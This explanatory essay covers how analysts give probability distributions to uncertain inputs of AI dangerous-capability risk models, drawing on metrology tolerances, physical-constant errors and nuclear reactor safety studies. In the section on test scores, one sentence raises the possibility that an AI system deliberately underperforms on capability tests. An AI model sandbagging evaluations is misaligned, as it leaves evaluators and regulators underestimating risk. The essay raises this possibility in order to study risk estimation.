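# Assumed or elicited: how uncertain inputs to AI dangerous-capability estimates get their probability distributions

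## What the uncertain inputs are and how they receive distributions

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as launching a major cyberattack or releasing a pathogen. The large AI companies set thresholds on these tests and assign safeguards to each threshold. But the tests measure only the system, and harm also depends on factors such as how many people want to misuse it, how often they try, and how much damage a successful attempt does. To relate test results to harm, analysts build a risk model, a formula or simulation that combines several quantities to estimate how likely harm is and how large it would be.

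Those quantities are the model's inputs (often called parameters), and nobody has measured most of them. An analyst who does not know a number can still give it a probability distribution, which is a statement of which values are plausible and how plausible each one is. The distribution may come from the analyst's own assumption, structured questioning of experts or, where records exist, data. Engineers have used such distributions for decades, while AI researchers began recently and with far less data.

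### From a test score to an estimate of harm

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, a paper from the organisation SaferAI, build the yearly harm from one type of attack out of four factors:

yearly harm = actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success

In an invented example, 20 criminal groups each make 10 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage, so the expected damage is $4 million a year. If an AI system then scores well on a test and the analyst concludes that groups using it would succeed 4% of the time, the estimate doubles to $8 million. With the same score, the estimate would be $80 million if there were 200 groups and $800,000 if there were two. Further testing of the AI system cannot settle which estimate is right. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues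 (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, accordingly treat capability scores as inputs to a risk model, never as its outputs. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop on the subject, also calls for explicit models of the causal steps between a system's capabilities and the resulting damage.

Three different things are uncertain in this calculation, and they call for different evidence.

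One uncertain input is the test result itself. A system that solves 6 of 20 tasks has a measured success rate of 30%, but so few tasks leave its true rate uncertain. The Wilson score method, which *CogniLoad* (2025) uses for the error bars of a reasoning benchmark, gives a 90% interval of 16% to 48%. An interval of this kind would contain the true rate in 90% of repeated experiments. With 60 of 200 tasks solved, the interval shrinks to 25% to 36%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) plots error bars for a 20-question test of tool use and argues against the usual normal approximation for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

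Adding more questions to a test reduces sampling error but does not correct for abilities the test misses. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, take the result of a set of tests to be the highest level of danger that the tests detect. In their model, testers can overlook an ability that the system has but cannot find one that it lacks, so the result is a lower bound on the true level. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, with a constant detection rate *r*, the gap between the true and detected levels follows an exponential distribution with an average of about 1/*r*, so doubling the sensitivity roughly halves the expected underestimate. Murray and colleagues treat the test results as accurate. They expect that if they included the chance that testers had failed to draw out a system's full ability, or that the system had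 deliberately underperformed, this one probability would outweigh every other input, because it would push all their estimates in the same direction.

The next input is uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with an AI system than without it. A benchmark task is clearly stated and has a known answer, whereas a criminal group faces a defended target and has to notice and fix the AI system's mistakes. Somebody has to judge how far success on the task carries over to a real attack. The 4% in the example came from this judgement.

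The remaining inputs are facts about the world, such as how many people intend to attack and how much damage a successful attack causes. They would be uncertain even if AI did not exist, but AI could also affect them. Murray and colleagues ask experts whether an AI system would draw in new attackers, speed up the attempts or increase the damage, so their models give the number of actors a baseline value and its own uplift.

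The amount of available evidence varies by field. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that cybersecurity specialists can use decades of breach reports and vulnerability databases, while biological risk specialists have no comparable record and must reason about attacks that have not happened.

### Assigned, elicited and fitted distributions

An analyst estimates a fitted distribution from data on the quantity itself. For example, a statistician with a log of attempts by 300 groups could choose a family of curves and find the one that best matches the log. The data must come from conditions similar to those being modeled. Mishra (2002), in *Assigning probability distributions to input parameters of performance assessment models*, a report for Sweden's nuclear waste management company, warns against using rainfall data from arid climates to model semi-tropical ones. Similarly,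 records from before an AI system's release don't show its effects. Murray and colleagues find that reports of incidents involving AI are too scarce for statistics and not necessarily informative about newer systems.

An assigned distribution is one the analyst chooses, by convention or personal judgement. In the Swedish waste company's earlier safety calculations, for example, analysts had a reasonable value and a pessimistic value for most inputs, and gave them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 respectively. Mishra lists common conventions. An analyst who knows only the limits of a quantity can use a uniform distribution, which makes every value between them equally likely. An analyst who also has a most likely value can use a triangular distribution, which peaks at that value.

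An elicited distribution is one that an analyst builds from experts' judgements, gathered by a set procedure. *The probabilistic elicitation of subjective data* (2014), a guide from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), divides the work into eight stages, from documenting the variables and choosing the experts to showing them the combined distribution and refining it. In one of its methods, the expert first gives a feasible range for the quantity and then a middle value. Next, the expert divides the interval between the bottom of the range and the middle value so that a £10 bet on the quantity falling in the lower part looks as attractive as the same bet on the upper part. The dividing point is the lower quartile, and the expert finds the upper quartile the same way above the middle value. In the guide's example, the expert settles on a lower quartile of 20%, a middle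 value of 30% and an upper quartile of 35%. The facilitator then finds the curve that passes closest to these points, a normal distribution with a mean of 29% and a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. Finally, the expert checks whether the curve's 5th and 95th percentiles make sense and revises if they do not.

Assigned and elicited distributions both rest on judgement, so Mishra seems right to put informal judgement and formal elicitation under one heading, subjective assessment. They differ in whose judgement it is, how it was obtained, and what record remains. An analyst who phones two specialists and then writes down a range has assigned a distribution, even if the specialists were excellent. If the same two specialists had answered fixed questions separately and given written reasons, the distribution would be elicited, and it would be easier to check even if the numbers were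 identical.

An elicited distribution is not automatically more accurate than an assumed one. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) observes that the results of qualitative elicitation depend heavily on the choice of experts, the design and the facilitator, and there is no reason to think numerical elicitation is different. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) lists a related failure, in which the experts who supply a model's inputs sometimes also validate the model. An assumed distribution can also be chosen carefully. For one step of a ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues document their estimate better than many expert panels do, giving a best guess of 50%, a range of 20% to 90%, their reasons, and a warning that the source material is weak.

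The three routes can also be combined. Bayesian updating starts from a distribution based on judgment and revises it by a fixed rule as data arrive, so what begins as an assumption may end up mostly fitted to data. For many AI inputs, those data are not yet available.

### Turning a range into a lognormal distribution

Experts often give a range and leave the analyst to choose the distribution. For quantities that cannot fall below zero and might be very large, analysts often choose a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity is normally distributed. This choice is convenient, and it also has a theoretical basis. Mishra notes that the product of many independent quantities tends towards a lognormal distribution, whatever their individual distributions.

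Two numbers fix the curve. Write *q*₀₅ for the 5th percentile and *q*₉₅ for the 95th. The range between them is the 90% credible interval, which expresses a belief: whoever states it is 90% sure that the value lies inside. Then

$$\mu = \frac{\ln q_{05} + \ln q_{95}}{2}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{\ln q_{95} - \ln q_{05}}{3.29}, \qquad \text{mean} = e^{\mu + \sigma^2/2}$$

The 3.29 is twice 1.645, because the middle 90% of a normal distribution extends 1.645 standard deviations to each side of its centre.

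Suppose an expert believes that a group makes between 2 and 50 attempts a year. The logarithms of these bounds are 0.69 and 3.91, so μ is 2.30 and the median is *e*^2.30, or 10. Sigma is 3.22/3.29, or 0.98. The mean is about 16, well above the median because of the long upper tail. The curve also implies a 1% chance of more than 97 attempts, a figure the expert did not give.

The choice of curve affects the mean. If the analyst treats 2 and 50 as hard limits, a uniform distribution has a mean of 26, while a triangular distribution that peaks at 10 has a mean of about 21.

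The mean also depends on what "90% sure" means. Dstl reports that people judge medians and proportions fairly well but the tails of a distribution poorly, which is a problem for a method that starts from the tails. Suppose the expert is overconfident, and ranges of this width contain the truth only 70% of the time. With the same two numbers from the expert, the divisor falls from 3.29 to 2.07, sigma rises to 1.55, and the mean rises from 16 to 33. The result therefore depends heavily on calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often things turn out as stated.

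### Epistemic uncertainty and variability

The range "2 to 50 attempts a year" is ambiguous. It could mean that groups differ and nine in ten of them fall in that range, or that the expert is 90% sure the average lies there.

An input's distribution can represent variability, meaning real differences between cases or occasions, or epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. The US Environmental Protection Agency's policy document *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis* (1997) makes the practical distinction that further study can reduce epistemic uncertainty but can usually only describe variability better.

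The two meanings give very different totals for the same 20 groups. If 2 to 50 describes how groups differ, the busy ones offset the quiet ones, and the total comes to about 320 attempts a year with a standard deviation of about 90. If the range describes ignorance of the average, any error in the average applies to all 20 groups, and the 90% credible interval for the total runs from 40 to 1,000. An analyst who mistakes ignorance of the average for variation between groups will therefore report far too narrow a range.

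Murray and colleagues ask experts for epistemic uncertainty, expressed as ranges for an average. They acknowledge that where a few extreme attacks do most of the damage, such a range does not describe those extremes, and the method probably understates the total risk. They suggest modelling such tails separately.

### Monte Carlo simulation and sensitivity analysis

Once every input has a distribution, the analyst has to carry all of them through the formula together. Monte Carlo simulation does this by repetition:

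1. Write down the formula and decide which inputs are uncertain.
2. Give each of those inputs a distribution.
3. Draw one value at random from each distribution. One draw might give 31 groups, 6 attempts each, a success rate of 1.1% and damage of $2.4 million.
4. Compute the result for that draw, here about $4.9 million, and store it.
5. Repeat many thousands of times, then sort the stored results and read off the median, the mean and the percentiles.

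In the invented example, the four inputs could have lognormal distributions with 90% credible intervals of 5 to 80 groups, 2 to 50 attempts, a success rate of 0.5% to 8%, and damage of $100,000 to $10 million. A beta distribution would suit the success rate better because it cannot exceed 1, but with these numbers the choice hardly matters. The medians are the values used at the start, and the median result is again $4 million a year. But the 90% credible interval for the result runs from $130,000 to $123 million, and the mean is $35 million, almost nine times the product of the four medians.

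These figures assume that the inputs are independent, but they may well not be. Easier attacks should attract more attackers, and Murray and colleagues concede that they do not model this link. In the example, a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of the number of groups and the success rate raises the mean from $35 million to $50 million. The EPA requires analysts to discuss and account for such dependencies.

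Sensitivity analysis measures how much each input contributes to the uncertainty or level of the result. When the result is a product of independent lognormal inputs, each input's share is easy to calculate because the squared sigmas add up. Damage accounts for 45% of the total here, attempts for 22%, and the number of groups and the success rate for 16% each. The capability test informed only the success rate. If the analyst learned that this rate was exactly 2%, the interval for yearly harm would still run from $170,000 to $92 million. In more complicated models, analysts use rank correlations or plot the results against each input. PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, restates the EPA's advice to run a rough sensitivity analysis first and give distributions only to the inputs that matter. For AI, this would often mean spending less effort on the test score and more on the attackers.

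### The question of defensibility

Suppose a regulator would block the release of an AI system if the expected yearly loss exceeded $20 million. Multiplying the middle values gives $4 million, so the regulator would allow the release. The simulated mean is $35 million, so the regulator would block it. If the expert on attempts was overconfident to the degree described earlier, the mean is really $72 million, even though the test score is the same in all three cases.

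Probability theory requires only that a person's beliefs be consistent with one another. Two consistent people can hold very different views about the same input, and the theory does not settle whose range to use. A distribution has to be justified by data, by the way someone obtained it, by how well the same people did on questions with known answers, or by showing that rival distributions would lead to the same decision. Engineers have a routine way to judge whether a distribution for the dimensions of a machined part is defensible enough to base a decision on, and it usually doesn't involve a panel of experts.

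## How an engineering tolerance becomes a distribution

A resistor marked 100 ohms ±5% has a nominal value of 100 ohms and a tolerance, or permitted deviation from that value, of 5%, so its resistance should lie between 95 and 105 ohms. Engineers rarely measure such a part before building a circuit with it. To work out how much the circuit's behaviour might vary, they need a probability distribution for the resistance, but the marking gives only the two limits.

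The rules for turning tolerance limits into a distribution come from metrology, the science of measurement. The standard text is *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM). Engineers call it the GUM, after its subtitle, *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*. A supplement, also titled *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008) and cited here in the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) edition, extends the rules to Monte Carlo simulation.

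### Type A and Type B evaluation

JCGM sorts uncertainties by how the analyst estimates them. A Type A evaluation uses repeated observations. If the engineer measures the resistor *n* times and the readings have a standard deviation of *s*, their average has a standard deviation of *s*/√*n*. Ten readings with a standard deviation of 0.3 ohms therefore give an average with a standard deviation of about 0.1 ohms.

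A Type B evaluation uses anything else: earlier measurements, experience with the material, a manufacturer's specification, a calibration certificate or a handbook. The analyst turns this information into a standard deviation, and the conversion depends on what the source claims. JCGM gives these examples:

- A certificate gives the mass of a steel kilogram to within 240 micrograms, at three standard deviations. The analyst divides by 3 and gets 80 micrograms.
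- A certificate gives the resistance of a ten-ohm reference resistor to within 129 micro-ohms, with 99% confidence. The analyst assumes a normal distribution, divides by 2.58 and gets 50 micro-ohms.
- A handbook lists the thermal expansion of copper as 16.52 millionths per degree, with an error that should not exceed 0.40. The analyst treats every value within those limits as equally likely, divides 0.40 by √3 and gets 0.23.
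- A machinist thinks there is a fifty-fifty chance that a part is between 10.07 and 10.15 mm long. The analyst assumes a normal distribution, multiplies the half-width of 0.04 mm by 1.48 and gets 0.06 mm.

The machinist is doing what risk analysts ask experts to do. In JCGM, a Type B distribution like his expresses a "degree of belief", or subjective probability, and enters the calculation on the same terms as a Type A one. In one example, repeated readings of a voltage have a standard uncertainty of 12 microvolts, and the voltmeter's specification contributes another 8.7, based on an assumption about what the manufacturer meant. The analyst squares both, adds them and takes the square root, which gives about 15 microvolts.

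JCGM holds that a Type B evaluation can be as reliable as a Type A one, especially when the Type A evaluation uses few observations. A standard deviation calculated from ten readings is itself uncertain by 24%, and one calculated from fifty is still uncertain by 10%.

A tolerance usually enters a calculation as a distribution that the analyst has assigned, though the terminology can obscure this. *Numerical aspects in the evaluation of measurement uncertainty* uses "elicitation" for the whole step from knowledge of an input to its distribution, even when the analyst knows only two endpoints and consults no one. Engineers rely on subjective probability, as AI risk analysts do, so if engineers' distributions are easier to defend, the reason must be something other than the kind of probability they use.

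### Maximum entropy and the uniform distribution

When an analyst knows only the limits, JCGM recommends a uniform distribution, and OIML derives this choice from the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes introduced. The entropy of a probability density *g* is

$$S[g] = -\int g(x)\,\ln g(x)\,dx$$

Entropy is larger when the density spreads the probability more evenly. If we divide the resistor's range into four bins of 2.5 ohms and replace the integral with a sum, equal probabilities of 25% give an entropy of 1.39. Probabilities of 10%, 40%, 40% and 10% give 1.19, and putting all the probability in one bin gives zero.

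The principle tells the analyst to pick, from all the densities that fit the information, the one with the highest entropy. If the information consists of a lower limit *a* and an upper limit *b*, compare any candidate *g* with the uniform density *u* = 1/(*b* − *a*):

$$\ln(b-a) - S[g] = \int_a^b g(x)\,\ln\frac{g(x)}{u}\,dx \;\ge\; 0$$

The left side is the entropy of the uniform density minus the entropy of the candidate. The integral on the right is never negative, and it is zero only when *g* and *u* are the same, so the uniform density has the highest entropy. A density with a peak at 100 ohms would have lower entropy because it concentrates probability near that value, and the marking gives no reason to do so.

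The principle gives a normal distribution when the analyst has a best estimate and a standard deviation, and an exponential distribution when the analyst has only a best estimate of a quantity that cannot be negative. For example, an analyst who knew only that a criminal group makes about 10 attacks a year would get an exponential distribution with a 90% credible interval of 0.5 to 30 attacks.

The triangular distribution can also be derived from uniform ones. Two 100-ohm resistors in series, each with a ±5% tolerance, have a total resistance between 190 and 210 ohms. If their resistances are independent and uniformly distributed, the total has a triangular distribution, because far more combinations add up to about 200 ohms than to about 190.

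The limits themselves may be uncertain. OIML gives the example of a voltage certified as 10.0 ± 0.1 volts. The 0.1 is probably a rounded figure, so the true half-width could be anything from 0.05 to 0.15 volts. Accounting for this wide range raises the standard deviation only from 0.058 to 0.060 volts. JCGM still regards the uniform distribution as provisional, and advises the analyst to get more data if an input of this kind contributes much to the final uncertainty.

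### When the choice of shape matters

The table compares the resistor with a quantity that someone estimates to be between 0.03 and 3, the kind of hundredfold range experts give for poorly known inputs.

| Range | Assigned distribution | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 to 105 ohms | Uniform | 100 | 2.9 |
| 95 to 105 ohms | Triangular, peak at 100 | 100 | 2.0 |
| 95 to 105 ohms | Normal, limits enclose 95% | 100 | 2.6 |
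| 0.03 to 3 | Uniform | 1.5 | 0.86 |
| 0.03 to 3 | Log-uniform | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 0.03 to 3 | Lognormal, limits at 5th and 95th percentiles | 0.80 | 2.0 |

For the resistor, the analyst's choice of distribution does not change the mean, and it changes the standard deviation by a factor of about 1.4 at most. JCGM remarks that such spreads are "surprisingly similar" given how much more an analyst must know to justify the narrower distributions. The shape also matters little when the resistance goes into a formula that is not a simple sum. At 10 volts, the average current through the resistor is 100.08 milliamps if its resistance is uniformly distributed and 100.04 if the distribution is triangular.

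For the hundredfold range, from 0.03 to 3, the highest mean is more than twice the lowest. The uniform distribution gives equal probability to intervals of equal length, so it puts 67% of the probability above 1 and only 9% below 0.3. The log-uniform distribution makes the logarithm uniform, so it puts half of the probability between 0.03 and 0.3 and half between 0.3 and 3. The lognormal also has half of its probability below 0.3, but it puts 5% above 3, and these large values raise its mean above that of the log-uniform.

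Two features of the ranges explain the difference. First, any distribution that stays between 95 and 105 ohms has a mean within those limits, so two analysts who accept the limits can disagree about the mean by at most 11%. For the other range, they could disagree by a factor of 100. Second, the midpoint of the resistor's range is almost the same whether it is calculated by subtraction (100 ohms) or by ratios (99.9 ohms). The midpoint of the wide range is 1.5 by subtraction and 0.3 by ratios, so an analyst has to decide which the expert had in mind. An expert who gives limits a hundredfold apart is probably thinking in ratios, and would be surprised that a uniform distribution between them gives only a 9% chance of a value below 0.3.

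The disagreement grows when a risk model multiplies several such inputs. With three independent inputs, each between 0.03 and 3, the mean of the product is 3.5 if all three are uniform and 0.27 if all three are log-uniform. Expected harm therefore differs thirteenfold even though the limits are the same.

OIML recommends maximum entropy particularly for quantities that nobody has measured, which is an accurate description of most inputs to AI risk models. An analyst who applied the rule mechanically to the wide range would get 1.5, the highest of the three means. This might look like a cautious choice, and it is one if a larger value means more harm. If the input were the strength of a defence, the same rule would make the estimate of harm too low. (Whether a uniform distribution can represent ignorance at all is an older dispute, and it turns on the same choice of scale.)

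### What makes a tolerance defensible

A narrow range makes the shape unimportant only if the limits are right. For a manufactured part, there are five reasons to trust them.

1. The process is under control. Piano (2026), in *An Introduction to Measurement Uncertainty*, lists tool wear, vibration, temperature changes and variation in materials among the causes of scatter in manufactured dimensions. A factory can watch for these and correct them, so that next month's parts resemble last month's. One common tool is the control chart, a plot of measurements over time on which a drift becomes visible.

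2. Somebody inspects the parts and rejects those outside the limits. A tolerance is therefore partly a decision and only partly a prediction. If an expert puts a criminal group at between 2 and 50 attacks a year, nobody will send back the groups that make 80.

3. The measuring instruments have a traceable calibration. A laboratory has compared each instrument with a more accurate one, and that one with a better one still, in a chain that ends at a national standard. Two factories that both measure 100 ohms then mean the same thing by it.

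4. A supplier answers for the limits. The customer can return a bad batch and buy elsewhere, so a supplier who claims too narrow a tolerance pays for it. Since a wide tolerance is harder to sell, the supplier also has a reason not to be too cautious.

5. Failures come back as data. When a circuit misbehaves, an engineer can take out the resistor and measure it. JCGM requires analysts to revise their model of a measurement whenever observations show that it is incomplete, and recommends check standards, which are objects that a laboratory measures again and again to find out whether its results have shifted.

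These reasons concern the institutions around the probability distribution, not the distribution itself, and it is easy to borrow the distribution without the institutions. *From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) estimates whether language models save money in security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's computers for attacks. It treats its inputs as random variables centred on published benchmarks and runs a Monte Carlo simulation. The benchmark and the spread around it resemble a nominal value and its tolerance, but no supplier guarantees how far a given centre's staff salaries or time per alert will be from the benchmark.

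### Parts that do not follow the assumed distribution

Inspection keeps values within the tolerance limits but does not check how they are distributed between those limits. Suppose a manufacturer measures every 100-ohm resistor, sells those within 1% of nominal at a higher price and marks the rest ±5%. The ±5% batch then contains no resistors between 99 and 101 ohms, where the triangular and normal distributions peak. If the remaining values are evenly spread, the mean is still 100 ohms and the standard deviation is 3.2 ohms. Assuming a uniform distribution underestimates the standard deviation by about a tenth, and assuming a triangular distribution underestimates it by more than a third.

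OIML covers another case in which values cluster near the limits. A quantity that swings regularly, as a room's temperature might under a thermostat, spends most of its time near the two extremes because it changes slowly as it reverses direction. Its distribution is therefore U-shaped. If a resistance swung between 95 and 105 ohms in this way, its standard deviation would be 3.5 ohms.

A drifting process is worse, because it moves the mean. If a worn machine makes resistors that all lie between 103 and 105 ohms and average 104, every one passes inspection. Still, any batch within the limits has a mean within 5 ohms of nominal and a standard deviation of at most 5 ohms, whatever the shape of its distribution.

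The larger danger is a deviation that all the parts share, like the error in the average that applied to all 20 criminal groups. If ten of these resistors in series vary independently, with uniform distributions, their total has a 90% chance of lying between 985 and 1,015 ohms. If all ten came off the same worn machine and deviate equally, the 90% range widens to 955 to 1,045 ohms. An engineer who suspects this can check by measuring thirty resistors in a few minutes. Treating a tolerance as a distribution still works in these cases mainly because checking is so quick.

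### Stated uncertainties that proved too small

Measurements of fundamental physical constants, such as the speed of light, are slow and expensive to check. They are made at the limit of what instruments can do, and often no better measurement exists to compare with. In *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) reviewed historical measurements and recommended values, and found that even these very careful physicists had consistently underestimated their errors. They attribute this to systematic errors, which push every reading the same way. Estimating these errors takes subjective judgement, and the results resemble the overconfidence that psychologists find when people judge uncertain quantities.

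Taking more readings does not reduce a systematic error that all the readings share, so data can make a value seem more certain than it is. In *Systematic errors in physical constants*, Youden observes that when two laboratories measured the same constant, their values almost always differed by many times the error either had stated. The laboratories had often derived these errors from a series of observations under carefully controlled conditions, which is a Type A evaluation, yet the stated errors were too small.

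The problem extends beyond the older constants. In *Not Normal*, Bailey (2016) collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, physics and comparisons between laboratories. He paired measurements of the same quantity and divided the difference between them by their combined standard uncertainty. If the stated uncertainties were right and the errors normally distributed, this ratio would exceed 2 for 4.6% of pairs and 5 for fewer than one in a million. For physical constants, it exceeded 2 for 22% of pairs and 5 for 7.8%.

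His most telling metrology data come from comparisons in which national laboratories measured the same standards. These laboratories are at the top of the calibration chain, and in studies of this kind no participant knows the expected answer or the others' results, so none can drift towards a consensus. Yet 23% of pairs differed by more than two units and 6.2% by more than five. A range covering 95% of the disagreements would have to extend to 5.7 units, compared with 1.96 for a normal distribution.

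Bailey attributes the large disagreements to mistakes and to effects that nobody had thought of. For instance, physicists measuring the mass of the Z boson at the LEP particle collider noticed odd variations in the machine's magnetic field. They eventually traced the variations to current that leaked from a nearby electric railway and ran along the collider's vacuum pipe, an effect that no uncertainty budget drawn up beforehand would have included.

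*Scientific progress goes zig-zag* (2016) quotes the Particle Data Group, which compiles measurements in particle physics, as seeing mostly a "dull progression toward greater precision" in its records, but disputes this description. Bailey's figures suggest that the group is partly right about the best-studied cases. For the properties of stable particles, 9.1% of pairs differed by more than two units, only twice the expected share. But 0.7% differed by more than five, thousands of times the expected share.

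Overconfidence at the top of the calibration chain hardly undermines the tolerance on a resistor, because the tolerance is so much coarser than the calibration. The reference resistor in JCGM's example has a standard uncertainty of five parts per million. If its true error were ten times that, the measured value of a 100-ohm resistor would be off by 0.005 ohms, while the tolerance is 5 ohms. An expert's judgment used as an input to a risk model has no such margin, because the expert's range is itself the best information available. In this respect the input is more like a physical constant than a resistor.

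Physicists measure their overconfidence and correct for it. Europhysics News (1987) describes how the 1986 revision of the fundamental constants began with a fit to 35 observations. These disagreed so much that the revisers multiplied the uncertainties from the fit by 1.89. They then removed 13 observations, most of them because they carried very little weight and two older ones partly because they were discrepant, and fitted the remaining 22. Grégis (2019), in *Assessing accuracy in measurement*, sets out contrasting views on how generous stated uncertainties should be, some favouring safety and others precision, and argues that science achieves accuracy gradually by correcting errors. Shlyakhter (1994) applies the same approach to risk assessment. He uses past errors in physical measurements, population forecasts and energy forecasts to estimate how often the truth falls far outside experts'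 ranges, and proposes widening the distributions in risk models accordingly.

Widening affects the two ranges in the table very differently. Multiplying the standard deviation of the resistor's normal distribution by 1.89, a factor used here only as an illustration, raises it from 2.6 ohms to 4.8 and leaves the mean at 100. For the lognormal between 0.03 and 3, multiplying the standard deviation of the logarithm by the same factor raises the mean from 0.80 to about 10, more than three times the upper limit that the expert gave.

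## Reactor safety: from assumed failure rates to expert panels

In the early 1970s, no commercial light-water reactor had suffered a core melt, the accident in which a reactor's fuel overheats and melts, so engineers had no record from which to estimate its probability. The US government's 1975 Reactor Safety Study, usually known as WASH-1400, calculated the probability instead. It used event trees, which start from a mishap such as a broken pipe and follow every combination of safety systems working or failing, and fault trees, which trace a system's failure back to the pumps, valves and human errors that could cause it. Once each component has a failure probability, the trees yield a probability for the whole accident.

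### Failure rates in WASH-1400

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Failure Data, Appendix III to Reactor Safety Study* (1975) drew its component failure rates from the US military, NASA, general industry and nuclear plants. For a given type of component, these sources generally agreed to within a factor of 10 to 100. Study team members with experience of reliability work and plant operation judged how much weight to give each source, then chose a range that covered about 90% of the data points. They rounded each end of the range to 1 or 3 times a power of ten, treated the ends as the 5th and 95th percentiles, and used the lognormal distribution that those two percentiles define.

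For the emergency diesel generators that power a plant when the grid fails, the team judged that between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 attempts to start would fail, giving a lognormal with a median of 3.2% and a mean of 4.0%. For a diesel already running under emergency load, the range was 0.0003 to 0.03 failures an hour. This distribution was partly fitted to data and partly assigned by judgment. The industrial sources had reported only 0.0001 to 0.001 failures an hour, but the team set its upper bound at thirty times the highest reported figure, presumably because it expected emergency loads to be harsher than ordinary service.

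The reactors' own records were thin, because plants had kept them with little thought of statistics. Plants reported about 700 failures and anomalies in 1972. The team used 303 of them, the safety-related ones from the 17 plants that had operated for the whole year. They calculated the failure probability per demand by dividing failures by demands, where demands equal plants times components per plant times tests per component. If each of the 17 plants had two diesels and tested them monthly, there would be 408 demands a year, and 12 failures would give a probability of 2.9%. Where such averages existed, the team used them to set and check the ranges.

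The team wanted results accurate to about a factor of ten, and reported that it made little difference whether a range covered 85%, 90% or 95% of the probability. They were right by that standard, because if a range spans a factor of 100, the mean is 3.6 times the median when the range covers 85% and 2.0 times when it covers 95%. It is more of a concern that each distribution combined real differences among about 100 reactors with uncertainty from poor data. As with the 20 criminal groups, only the real differences average out across many reactors.

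### The Lewis review

The study was controversial from the start, and in 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission appointed a review group that included critics and defenders of the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the estimated probability of a core melt was too high or too low, but they were sure that the error bounds on the study's accident probabilities were in general "greatly understated". They thought the factor of 5 that the study gave as the uncertainty in its result was too small, but had no time to work out a better number.

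The reviewers were not very worried about the lognormal distributions. Some of the data did not look lognormal, and in some fits every point lay on the same side of the curve, but they doubted that this would distort an estimate by more than a factor of two or three. They also accepted subjective probabilities as necessary, comparing them to the starting odds in a horse race, which are only opinions but agree remarkably well with results over the long run. The opinions had to come from people with experience of the type of event, and the study had to label them as opinions, which it often failed to do. The reviewers found the subjective probabilities more acceptable because people had guessed only the probabilities of individual steps, not the probability of a core melt itself. They wanted extra caution for steps with no track record, such as the rupture of the reactor's pressure vessel.

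They objected to the error bounds mostly because the team had left out some of the uncertainty. The team had studied two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others without widening the range. It had not carried the uncertainty about some containment failures through to the end of the calculation. It had also struggled with common-cause failures, in which a single event disables several components that the trees treat as independent.

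One common-cause calculation drew particular scorn. The team needed the probability that three neighbouring control rods, which shut the reactor down, would all fail. If the rods fail independently, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the answer is 10⁻¹². If one failure in every hundred takes the other rods with it, the answer is 10⁻⁶. The team treated these as the lower and upper bounds of a lognormal distribution and took their geometric mean:

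$$\sqrt{10^{-12} \times 10^{-6}} = 10^{-9}$$

Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". The lower bound was absurdly low, and nothing showed that the two bounds lay symmetrically around the truth. With a normal distribution, the team would have taken the ordinary average, 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 500 times higher than 10⁻⁹. The lognormal does not really support the lower figure either. If the bounds are its 5th and 95th percentiles, 10⁻⁹ is only the median, and the mean is about 7 × 10⁻⁶, which is above the upper bound.

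The reviewers much preferred a later analysis by the commission's staff, who had found one case of an inoperable shutdown system in 659 reactor-years of operation. A plant that tests monthly would take about two weeks, on average, to discover such a fault. The chance that the system is not working at a given moment is therefore about 1/659 × 2/52, or 6 × 10⁻⁵, which is four to five times the WASH-1400 estimate. This analysis has little evidence behind it, but other analysts can check both the observation and the simple assumption it uses.

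Not everyone agreed with the reviewers about the size of the problem. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* estimated that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13, but also that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high. *WASH-1400* (1981), a journal paper, compares the study's predictions with operating experience. It cites a report from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the utilities' research body, which concluded that the bounds were perhaps understated but not necessarily "greatly". The commission sided with the reviewers. The campaign group WISE International quotes the commission's statement that it did not regard the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable.

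### Expert panels in NUREG-1150

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's next large assessment, *Severe Accident Risks*, better known as NUREG-1150, covered five American plants. The commission ordered a peer review of the 1989 draft because the results would shape its policy on severe accidents. Plant records could not supply some of the most important inputs, which described what happens after the fuel has melted. *Expert opinion in risk analysis*, an account of the NUREG-1150 method, argues that when events are too rare or too severe to study directly, the best information comes from people who have studied the phenomena.

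The WASH-1400 team had settled its ranges internally. The NUREG-1150 analysts put questions to outside panels and followed a ten-step procedure.

They first chose experts with different views, since a panel from a single laboratory might agree for the wrong reasons. They then trained the experts to express beliefs as probabilities and warned them about common biases, such as giving ranges that are too narrow or too close to the first number mentioned.

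The experts then broke each question into parts. To estimate the chance that burning hydrogen will crack the containment building, for example, an expert might put the chance that enough hydrogen collects at 50%, the chance that it ignites at 40%, and the chance that the resulting pressure exceeds the building's strength at 10%, which gives 2% overall. A colleague who arrives at 20% can see whether they disagree about the hydrogen or the building's strength. Engineers can also check each part against calculations or experiments.

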